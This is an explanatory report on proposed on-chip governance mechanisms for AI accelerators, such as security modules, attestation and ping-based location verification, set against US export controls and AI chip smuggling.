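# On-Chip Governance Mechanisms for AI Accelerators: The Center for a New American Security Designs

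## The enforcement problem and the CNAS proposals

On-chip governance mechanisms are security features inside a computer chip, or in the hardware around it, that help verify or enforce a rule about the chip. The rule might concern where the chip is, whether its owner may run it, or how large a computation it may be used in. Since January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has published a series of proposals for putting such features into AI chips. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the proposals represent only their authors' views. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips, but US officials have no reliable way to tell where a chip is once it has been sold once or twice. The proposals began as a response to this problem.

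### What the export rules cover

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video gaming and do thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the large majority of them. Training a model means running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers. Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong estimated in 2023 that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to train GPT-4. A single A100 would need more than six thousand years to match three months of that cluster's work, so a developer needs thousands of chips working together and constantly exchanging results over very fast links. Only a few allied countries make up the supply chain for the most advanced chips, which is a large part of why governments find chips attractive to control.

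The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Anyone shipping a chip above a set performance level to a listed country needs a license, and BIS announces in advance whether it will presume to grant or refuse one. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that the requirement also covers chips from foreign factories if they contain American components or the maker used American tools or software.

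Nvidia answered the first rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its top chips that complied with it. BIS banned those too in October 2023, and extended the license requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government then loosened its policy, lifting the H20 restriction in July 2025 and announcing in December that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Few H200s seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts the number that had entered mainland China by November 2026 at about 40,000.

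That same month BIS tightened the rules again. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule restores earlier license requirements and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list, citing the risk of diversion (the movement of an exported chip to a forbidden country or user).

### Why the rules are hard to enforce

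Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which sell to distributors, who may sell to resellers, who sell to whoever runs the machines. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise points out that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. The exporter's main duty is to check the buyer against the Entity List, the BIS list of blacklisted organizations. A smuggler gets around this check by setting up a shell company online, which takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose the company and add it to the list.

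The law gives chip sellers little reason to investigate buyers beyond the minimum, because a firm that stops there is fairly safe from penalties. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) note that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS reportedly hesitates to use its power to fine companies for unknowing ones. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and about $55 million for enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases that year exceeded that budget.

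The news outlet The Information reconstructed one of those cases from interviews with smugglers and Nvidia employees, and Grunewald and Fist retell it. A company in eastern China wanted to buy about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100s, then its most advanced AI chip, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center and had the chips installed there, because an order that large triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia. Some weeks later the chips went to China. CNAS's 2024 paper says only that the smuggler fooled "inspectors", which could suggest government officials, but they were Nvidia's own staff. The chips were in Malaysia on the day of the visit, but nobody had a way to check again the next month.

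Smugglers have since found ways to pass inspections after the chips are gone. Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information which found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China. A tracker in a shipment can expose one smuggling route, but it doesn't help with the many chips already in foreign data centers.

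### Why they are hard to target

Because officials cannot tell who holds a chip or what it is being used for, they write rules for whole countries. A hospital and a front company in the same country face the same license requirement. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, who wrote a 2024 paper for CNAS, think this problem gets worse with time. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer needs less hardware each year to reach a given dangerous capability, so a rule meant to block that capability has to cover more and more chips. Broader rules also give foreign companies a reason to drop American parts and suppliers. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also warned that countries where smuggling was found might face stricter controls. The November 2026 rule did roughly that to Malaysia and Singapore, though it excluded companies headquartered in the United States.

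Some Chinese companies use restricted chips without smuggling them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to Grunewald, such rentals were generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The November rule now requires a license for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS (2026) presents this as closing a way around the existing controls. On-chip location checks would not detect these rentals, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its paperwork says it is.

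### How many chips

Nobody has a count. There are documented cases, and there are statistical models that extrapolate from them.

Most of the cases that outsiders can find in public records are small. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study by the nonprofit C4ADS, traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Kondi says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Prosecutors allege much larger amounts. In the largest case, they say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on toward China, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived.

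Grunewald and Fist built the model of chip smuggling into China that later estimates rely on. It covers two routes. In one, small shell companies buy from resellers; in the other, cloud companies acting as fronts order in bulk and pass on a share. For the first route, they multiplied the number of vendors in China (between 38 and 150, based on press reports and their own search of Chinese shopping sites) by the chips each vendor sells in a month (between 17 and 1,000). The low ends give under 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. They then ran many random draws across ranges like these and got a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with plausible values from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At that median, smuggled chips would supply about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

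Tavenner cites a larger estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, but does not name its source. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. It gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Another possible source is the newsletter ChinaTalk, which estimated 452,000 "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's estimate of actual chips was 378,000, so Epoch's number is a better fit for Tavenner's, which is also a count of chips.

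| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | 2024 | about 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The ranges are as Epoch AI gives them. The three estimates agree quite well, but they share some source data. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took its vendor numbers for that year from the same CNAS paper. Epoch gives more weight to its other evidence, a tally of alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed.

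The evidence against Megaspeed is shaky. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Grunewald cites reporting that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China. Its weakest input is the share of smuggling that is ever discovered, which Epoch estimates at 10 to 80 percent.

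Customs data offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 60,000 chips through one country. A total in the hundreds of thousands is believable on this evidence, but nobody can say whether it is 200,000 or a million.

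### The two CNAS texts

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the first of the two central texts, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. It proposes enforcing the rules for AI chips on the chips themselves. Every high-performance data center chip would have a hardened security module that blocked it from operating unless its software was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip held a current operating license. *Secure, Governable Chips* recommends a White House order setting up a working group to get such mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. It estimates that leading firms could do the engineering in 18 months to four years. The scheme would also need a way to track who owns the chips and, where required, physical inspections.

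The second text, the December 2024 paper by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, is more cautious. It renames the idea "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and moves the security module to an appendix, as one of several supporting features. It puts country-level location verification first, as something chipmakers could implement immediately, and leaves licensing and limits on cluster size for after more research. Fist and his colleagues deny that they are asking for a remote off switch. They "do not strongly advocate for particular technical implementations", and concede that some of the mechanisms they like may prove ineffective or counterproductive. Instead of the White House order, they propose research funding, technical standards and easier export terms for chips with the right features.

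Fist, who co-wrote both papers, is an engineer and former head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. Burga came from research on human-robot interaction and did this work on an IAPS fellowship. Chilukuri directs CNAS's technology program and previously worked for Senator Michael Bennet and at the State Department. The December 2024 paper discloses funding from DALHAP Investments Ltd through the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported the 2025 smuggling paper. Erich Grunewald, its other author, is a former software engineer at IAPS. This is a small group of people, and Fist helped write both the remedy and the standard estimate of the problem, so the estimate's inputs deserve close scrutiny. Grunewald and Fist published those inputs in a form that lets others change them.

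### The mechanisms in brief

Across the two texts the proposals come down to a handful of parts:

- A security module is a small dedicated processor on the chip that holds secret keys, checks the firmware (the manufacturer's low-level software that starts and runs the chip) and can stop the chip from operating.
- A trusted execution environment is an isolated region of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read or alter.
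- Remote attestation is a signed statement from the chip that lets a distant party check its identity and what software it runs.
- Location verification, in the form the authors favor, times signals between a chip and servers at known places to work out the greatest distance the chip could be from them.
- An operating license is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops, and the authors speak of "offline licensing" when the chip can check it without a network connection.
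- Metering is a count of operations, time, data transfer or power that the chip keeps and its owner cannot easily falsify.
- Bandwidth bottlenecking restricts fast communication to a limited number of chips, so that a buyer cannot link them into a large training cluster.
- Tamper protection ranges from tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting signs of interference, to tamper-proof hardware, which should withstand it.

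## The security module that the design rests on

Most of the mechanisms on that list work only if some part of the chip is out of its owner's control. Without a secret key on the chip, any computer in Malaysia could answer a location check on its behalf, and an owner who can load altered firmware can simply delete the license check. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore built the example architecture in CNAS's January 2024 report around a hardened security module, and they want one on every high-performance data center AI chip. When the chip starts up, the module works through a short sequence:

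1. It checks that the firmware and other software are genuine.
2. It checks that they are up to date.
3. If the rules require an operating license for that chip, it checks for a current one.
4. If any of these checks fails, it blocks the chip from operating.

Once the security module has confirmed that the firmware is genuine, the firmware can enforce limits on how the owner uses the chip and produce signed statements about what the chip is running. Putting these functions in firmware makes the design adaptable, because the manufacturer can publish new firmware when the rules change, even though the hardware of an exported chip can't be redesigned.

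### How the chip checks its firmware

The checks depend on digital signatures, which use a matching pair of numbers called a private key and a public key. Whoever holds the private key can sign a file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the file has not changed since. The manufacturer has a pair for signing firmware, and each chip has its own pair that identifies it.

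The chip's private key must be stored where software cannot reach it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University used drivers, patents and experiments to work out how Nvidia's H100 does this, because Nvidia keeps most of the system closed. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses in the silicon, and only one small security processor can read it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the chip generate its own key, because a copy of a key supplied by an outside machine may remain on that machine.

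It matters that every chip has a different key. In an essay on the CNAS proposal and a similar one from RAND, Rohlf (2024) argues that each additional chip must cost an attacker about as much to break as the first. If attackers need custom equipment to extract each key, a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to spend a lot. But one exploitable bug in the chips' shared firmware would let an attacker break all of them cheaply.

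Signed firmware needs a starting point that nobody can alter, so engineers use a small program in read-only memory. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, this program reads the manufacturer's public keys from write-once memory and uses them to check the next piece of code before running it. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes hardware settings that at first allow only the read-only program to run. OpenTitan also supports signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, which is sensible because the checking program can't be replaced later.

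Each later stage checks the next in the same way. On the H100, the chain begins with a separate controller made by Microchip, on boards that have one, and then passes through three small processors inside the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

A signature check alone would accept every firmware version the manufacturer ever signed, including old ones with known flaws. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up, which Petrie (2024) calls a ratchet in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. The counter holds the lowest version number that the chip will accept, and installing a fixed version can raise that number so that the flawed version no longer runs.

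The ratchet stops an owner from returning to older firmware, but it doesn't make them install newer firmware. Petrie points out that someone whose chip last received an update before the flawed release can exploit that release indefinitely. Aarne, Fist and Withers write that users would have "no choice but to update", but a chip with no network connection cannot detect that a newer version exists, so forcing an update requires something that expires. The December 2024 CNAS paper lists forced updates among the purposes of offline licensing, since whoever issues the next license can require the new firmware first. The module's check for up-to-date firmware therefore depends in practice on its check for a license.

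The ratchet also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is a poor choice because an owner could copy its contents, use up a license and then restore the old contents. Signing the contents would not help, since the old copy would still have a valid signature. Fuses are much better because nobody can unburn one, but Petrie guesses that an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. That would be enough to count firmware versions or long-lasting licenses, but far too few to count calculations.

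O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing larger counts in protected flash memory. Flash is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so the chip might save its count once an hour and carry a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could keep work from being counted by cutting the power just before each save.

### One attestation exchange

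Remote attestation lets someone outside the building check these results. An export officer, for example, could use it to check whether a chip in a Malaysian data center is genuine and runs firmware with no known flaws.

1. The officer's computer generates a new random number, *n*, and sends it to the chip.
2. At startup the chip computed a hash of each piece of its firmware and of its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. Call the whole set of these measurements *m*. The chip signs *n* and *m* together with its private key and sends back *m*, the signature and a certificate.
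3. The certificate is a statement, signed by the manufacturer, that a certain public key belongs to a genuine chip. The officer's computer checks it against the manufacturer's own public key, and then uses the chip's public key to check the signature on *n* and *m*.
4. The computer compares *m* with the manufacturer's list of approved values.

Each element prevents a particular fraud. Without the random number, an owner could record one good answer and replay it for years. Without the certificate, anyone with a laptop could generate a key and claim it belonged to a chip. A genuine chip with altered firmware would pass if nobody compared the measurements.

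Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's actual procedure uses a longer chain of five certificates, leading up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier supplies its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, and it checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the other certificates have been revoked. The chip's report contains 64 measurements and fails if any of them differs from Nvidia's reference values. The chip signs the report with a separate key rather than the fused key itself. It derives this signing key from its fused secret and measurements of its early firmware, and uses the fused key to certify it.

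A successful exchange shows that whoever answered holds a genuine chip's key. If nobody has extracted that key, it also shows that the chip started with approved firmware. This check alone would hinder the smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other machines, because the private key is not printed on a label.

The exchange does not show where the chip is. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case would have given the same valid answers from China. A dummy server in Malaysia could also pass the officer's random number to a real chip abroad and return the reply as its own. The exchange does not reveal who is using the chip or what for, unless the firmware measures that too. Approved firmware may also contain an undiscovered flaw.

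The officer depends on the manufacturer at every step. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the approved measurements and runs the server that reports revocations. Petrie warns that anyone who gets hold of the manufacturer's signing key, by theft or with an employee's help, could make altered firmware look legitimate.

The owner can also ignore the request. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's system does not defend against denial of service. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who will notice when a rented machine stops responding, but an export officer who gets no reply cannot tell whether the chip is in China, broken or switched off. The operating license in the CNAS design addresses this, because a chip whose owner never answers eventually stops working.

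### What the trusted execution environment adds

Aarne, Fist and Withers assign enforcement to the security module and use a trusted execution environment, or TEE, to support claims about what a chip has been computing. With a TEE, an AI company could show a regulator how much computation a training run used without handing over its code or data. O'Gara and colleagues describe another use, in which a regulator tests a company's model inside a TEE without the regulator seeing the model or the company seeing the test.

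The H100 already has a TEE, which Nvidia sells as confidential computing. It works only with a similar feature in the server's main processor, from Intel or AMD. Data moves between the two processors encrypted, and a hardware firewall hides the protected memory and most of the GPU's control settings from the machine's operator. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the address range for those settings. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of them returned zero.

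O'Gara and colleagues doubt that governance always needs a TEE. A TEE has to run arbitrary programs, often shares memory with the rest of the processor, and may slow AI work with extra encryption. A separate security module that only encrypts, signs and checks signatures has fewer places where a flaw could occur, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that certain attacks on it are impossible. However, if a tampered meter gives the module a false count of operations, the module will still produce a valid signature for it.

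### How much of this already exists

According to Aarne, Fist and Withers, much of the functionality the design needs is already widely used on various chips, including the best AI chips. They point to three precedents, which differ greatly in who might want to cheat.

Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device. It is technically close to what CNAS proposes, and it too may have to resist someone who physically holds the device, such as a thief. Rohlf accepts that the Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years, but thinks this is weak evidence about AI chips, because defeating an export control is worth far more than breaking into a phone and a government would spend much more to do it.

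Google's case is a weaker precedent because Google holds the chips it checks and wants accurate results. It remotely verifies that intruders have not compromised the chips in its own data centers, whereas a check on a smuggled chip has to work even though the holder wants it to give a false result.

*Trusted Chips*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a Trusted Platform Module as a dedicated microcontroller, or part of one, that secures a computer with built-in cryptography. Many multiplayer games use these modules to catch cheaters. The computer's owner is the adversary here, but a game company can tolerate some cheating, and few players will buy laboratory equipment to defeat the module.

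The module is also much harder to bypass if it is inside the main chip rather than next to it. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that publishes an open security module design called Caliptra, warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate module by putting a device on the wires that connect it to other parts. Petrie concluded that the H100 probably had the essential features for offline licensing, largely because Nvidia's product brief mentions rollback protection. But according to the brief, the Microchip controller provides this protection, and that controller is outside the GPU. The GPU does use its own read-only program to check the signature on its first firmware a second time.

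Set against the CNAS design, Nvidia's chips look like this:

| Part of the design | On Nvidia's chips | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the chip | A unique key in fuses | Protection from a holder with laboratory equipment |
| Signed firmware | Present | The same protection |
| Rollback protection | Present | A way to make owners install new versions |
| Remote attestation | Present, mainly for customers' benefit | A consequence for owners who do not answer |
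| TEE | Up to 8 GPUs on Blackwell, 72 on Vera Rubin | Coverage of whole training clusters |
| Operating license | Petrie proposes adding it through firmware | The license check and the block |

The TEE has changed most since CNAS published its designs. On the H100 generation, up to eight GPUs can share one protected environment, but the data passing between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, still for at most eight GPUs. After Nvidia's announcement at the CES 2026 trade show, VentureBeat reported that Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, encrypts every internal connection. Nvidia now lists the rack as in full production. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to the NVLink switch and several network cards. Tech Edition's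 *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

In their December 2024 paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri called extending TEEs from single chips to whole clusters a promising direction. Nvidia has since extended them to a whole rack, because its customers want to protect their models and data, but training clusters are much larger. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s, and that many GPUs would fill nearly 1,400 Vera Rubin racks. A verifier with a valid report from every rack would still have to work out whether the racks were all training one model.

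Customers and regulators also have different needs. Owners can run the chip without confidential mode. In full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the chip's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A regulator who wanted to meter computation would want those counters on.

Aarne, Fist and Withers are right that most of the functions exist, but that is little guide to how much work remains. Nvidia built its features to protect a cloud customer from the company that runs the data center, and enforcing an export rule requires protection from the same company. This overlap helps, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list only "basic physical attacks" as within scope, such as using a device to listen in on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope on both Hopper (the H100's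 generation) and Blackwell. A smuggler can keep a chip for years and might have help from a government's laboratories. Aarne, Fist and Withers say that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against such opponents, and that the right defenses depend on whether a chip's setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

A foreign government would also have to take a lot on trust. Gu and colleagues could not even establish which of the H100's internal processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. Caliptra and OpenTitan could avoid this secrecy because outsiders can inspect their designs. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri want the US standards agency, NIST, to build on Caliptra and on FIPS 140-3, a federal standard with four levels of security for processors that handle secret keys.

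### The estimate of 18 months to four years

Aarne, Fist and Withers think chipmakers could probably close the gaps in functionality with moderate effort. They consider adequate hardware security the hardest part, especially tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing, and estimate that it would take 18 months to four years if leading firms commit to "involved technical effort". New chips would then still have to replace the ones already in use. In the same summary, they write that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months at best and most likely years.

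Eighteen months from publication was July 2025. In August, Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper still excluded sophisticated physical attacks. The estimate counts only from when firms take on the work, so this does not refute it, but it does show that the figure is not a forecast of when secure chips will arrive.

Petrie gives shorter times for a cruder product, a license system that uses only firmware. It might take three months to build as a proof of concept and six months in a more robust form, and could reach both new and already sold chips within a year. Petrie calls this a rough estimate because chipmakers do not publish the details needed to confirm it. Petrie also gives two to four years for a hardware version, but cites the CNAS report for that figure, so it is not an independent estimate.

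Other researchers are more pessimistic, though they give no numerical estimate of their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how states could check each other's AI development, finds "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in on-chip verification and major inherent obstacles to solving them. It adds that a flaw discovered late could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. O'Gara and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let that heat out. Rohlf also notes that governance circuits take up space on the chip that could otherwise hold more computing cores.

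Eighteen months seems believable for a chip that reveals tampering and goes to a country where inspectors can visit. Even four years is supported by little except the authors' judgment if the chip has to withstand a hostile state with no inspections.

Some designers have since moved away from a module of this kind. Aarne, the lead author of the January 2024 report, now works with Petrie on a different design. Their *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) discusses the international uses of a "guarantee processor" that accompanies each AI chip and makes verifiable claims about its past and future behavior. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), puts this processor and the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, but expects that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead spreads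 thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for a valid authorization by itself, so an attacker has no single module to disable.

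## Checking which country a chip is in

An export officer can use attestation to identify a chip, but not to find out where it is. Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, checks a chip's location by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly enough must be nearby. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined the method in detail in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* in 2024. Later that year, in December, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri put location checks first among their mechanisms.

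### Timing a signed reply

Whoever runs the checks, whether BIS or a chipmaker, needs servers at known places, which Brass and Aarne call landmarks. A landmark in Singapore, for example, sends a chip a new random number and records the time. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature. The landmark records the time again when the reply arrives and checks the signature. As with attestation, using a new number each time stops the owner from replaying an old reply.

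Call the time between sending and receiving RTT, for round-trip time, and call the chip's distance from the landmark *d*. The signal went out and back, so it traveled at least 2*d*. At speed *v* it cannot have traveled more than *v* × RTT. Therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

Light travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. In a vacuum it travels at about 300,000 km per second, and no signal can travel faster than that.

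Suppose a valid reply reaches Singapore after 8 milliseconds. At fiber speed, the chip is within 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km. Even if its owner had sent the signal at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 1,200 km. China's nearest province, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. It might be in Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore, because the method is poor at telling neighboring countries apart, though it is good at ruling out distant ones.

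A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum and about 20 through fiber. The choice between the two speeds therefore matters only for replies that take between 13 and 20 milliseconds.

Brass and Aarne write the formula with the one-way travel time, which gives the same distance. But measuring a one-way trip directly requires an accurate clock at both ends, and the chip's owner might tamper with its clock. Brass and Aarne point out that the system can rely on the landmark's clock alone, as it does when it times the round trip.

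### Slow networks

Most replies take much longer than the physical minimum. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance at fiber speed, whether the delay comes from the chip signing the number or from a router holding up the signal. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might go through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. They also report an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds. That would put the other end within 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any location, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

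To see how the method might work on real networks, they took published delays between data centers and imagined a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would answer with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fiber speed, that puts it within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. It doesn't rule out North Korea, but they think it extremely unlikely that a signal from there could reach Osaka so quickly. If a Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds, and the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. The measurement would then no longer rule out China, which would give an investigator a reason to look.

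At the absolute limit, the radius of the circle around Osaka for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the chip would fail the check despite being legal, because it could be in Shanghai as far as the measurement shows. Brass and Aarne tried this limit on a moderate number of real delays and expect legal chips to fail often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

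The simplest remedy is a closer landmark, in this case one in Tokyo. By one estimate, several landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need roughly one per major city or subregion. The expected total is several dozen at most.

More landmarks won't help much right beside a border. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's reply within one millisecond if signals travel at fiber speed, or within two-thirds of a millisecond if they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip also has to sign the number within that time.

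### How an owner might cheat

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but this gains little if the verifier clears only chips that reply quickly. To make the chip look nearer, the owner would have to shorten the signal's trip. A dummy server in Malaysia that forwards each challenge to a chip in China can't do this, because the time the landmark measures includes the trip to China and back.

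Delaying replies helps a cheating owner more when the verifier estimates a chip's position than when it only sets a maximum distance. Many geolocation systems estimate where a device probably is by comparing the delays from several landmarks. An owner can shift that estimate by slowing some replies more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues in 2010 that moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This is a good reason to check only whether a chip could be in a forbidden country. Brass and Aarne think this narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while finding a chip that could be anywhere needs more work.

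They also worry about dark fiber, spare capacity in existing cables that a company can lease for its own traffic. They put the price of a single strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a private line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Many of those likely to cheat probably already have access to such lines.

Dark fiber avoids the queues and detours of the public internet, so it could fool a verifier who infers distance from typical internet delays. It would not fool a verifier who assumes that signals travel at full fiber speed, because light goes no faster in a private strand than in a public one. A perfectly straight strand from Shanghai to Osaka would cut the round trip to about 14 milliseconds, from which this verifier would calculate the true distance of roughly 1,360 km. To make the chip look nearer, a smuggler would need a connection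 faster than fiber, such as a laser link through satellites. Brass and Aarne think this may not be feasible, because switching the signal from cable to laser and back takes time.

Attackers can also target the landmarks, because anyone who controls a landmark can make it report any time measurement they choose. In work by Jiang and colleagues, attackers who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved the apparent position by about 700 km. But a verifier who only wants to show that chips are outside China doesn't need landmarks inside China.

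The timing check works only if the chip's private key stays secret. A smuggler who extracts the key can copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, which will sign every challenge within a millisecond or two while the chip trains models in Shenzhen. The landmark would then certify the false location. If the key were in a separate part, the smuggler could get the same result by removing that part from the board and leaving it in Singapore. This is another reason to put the security module inside the main chip.

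Brass and Aarne assume that the key stays secret and leave the detailed cryptography to later work. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In tests the paper describes as small-scale, a prototype recognized GPUs it had already fingerprinted with up to 100 percent accuracy. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model and keep recognizing them as they aged, so for now location verification still depends on the key.

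### GPS and network addresses

GPS is an alternative that is accurate to a few meters under good conditions, but a receiver needs a clear signal from several satellites, and AI chips sit in data centers full of metal and radio interference. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted. Brass and Aarne cite one group of researchers who built equipment to fake them for about $200, and another, at the University of Texas, who used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course in 2013 without its instruments detecting the deception. A chip that calculates its position from a fake signal would sign the false position with its genuine key, so attestation doesn't protect against faked signals.

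A second option is to locate a chip from the networks it connects to. Phone companies locate handsets from the masts in range, and websites guess where their visitors are from their internet addresses. Visitors can defeat the website's method by routing their traffic through a proxy in another country. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical document by engineers from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Intel, describes location checks based on internet addresses as easy to fake this way. Methods that use masts or Wi-Fi would usually need an antenna on the chip.

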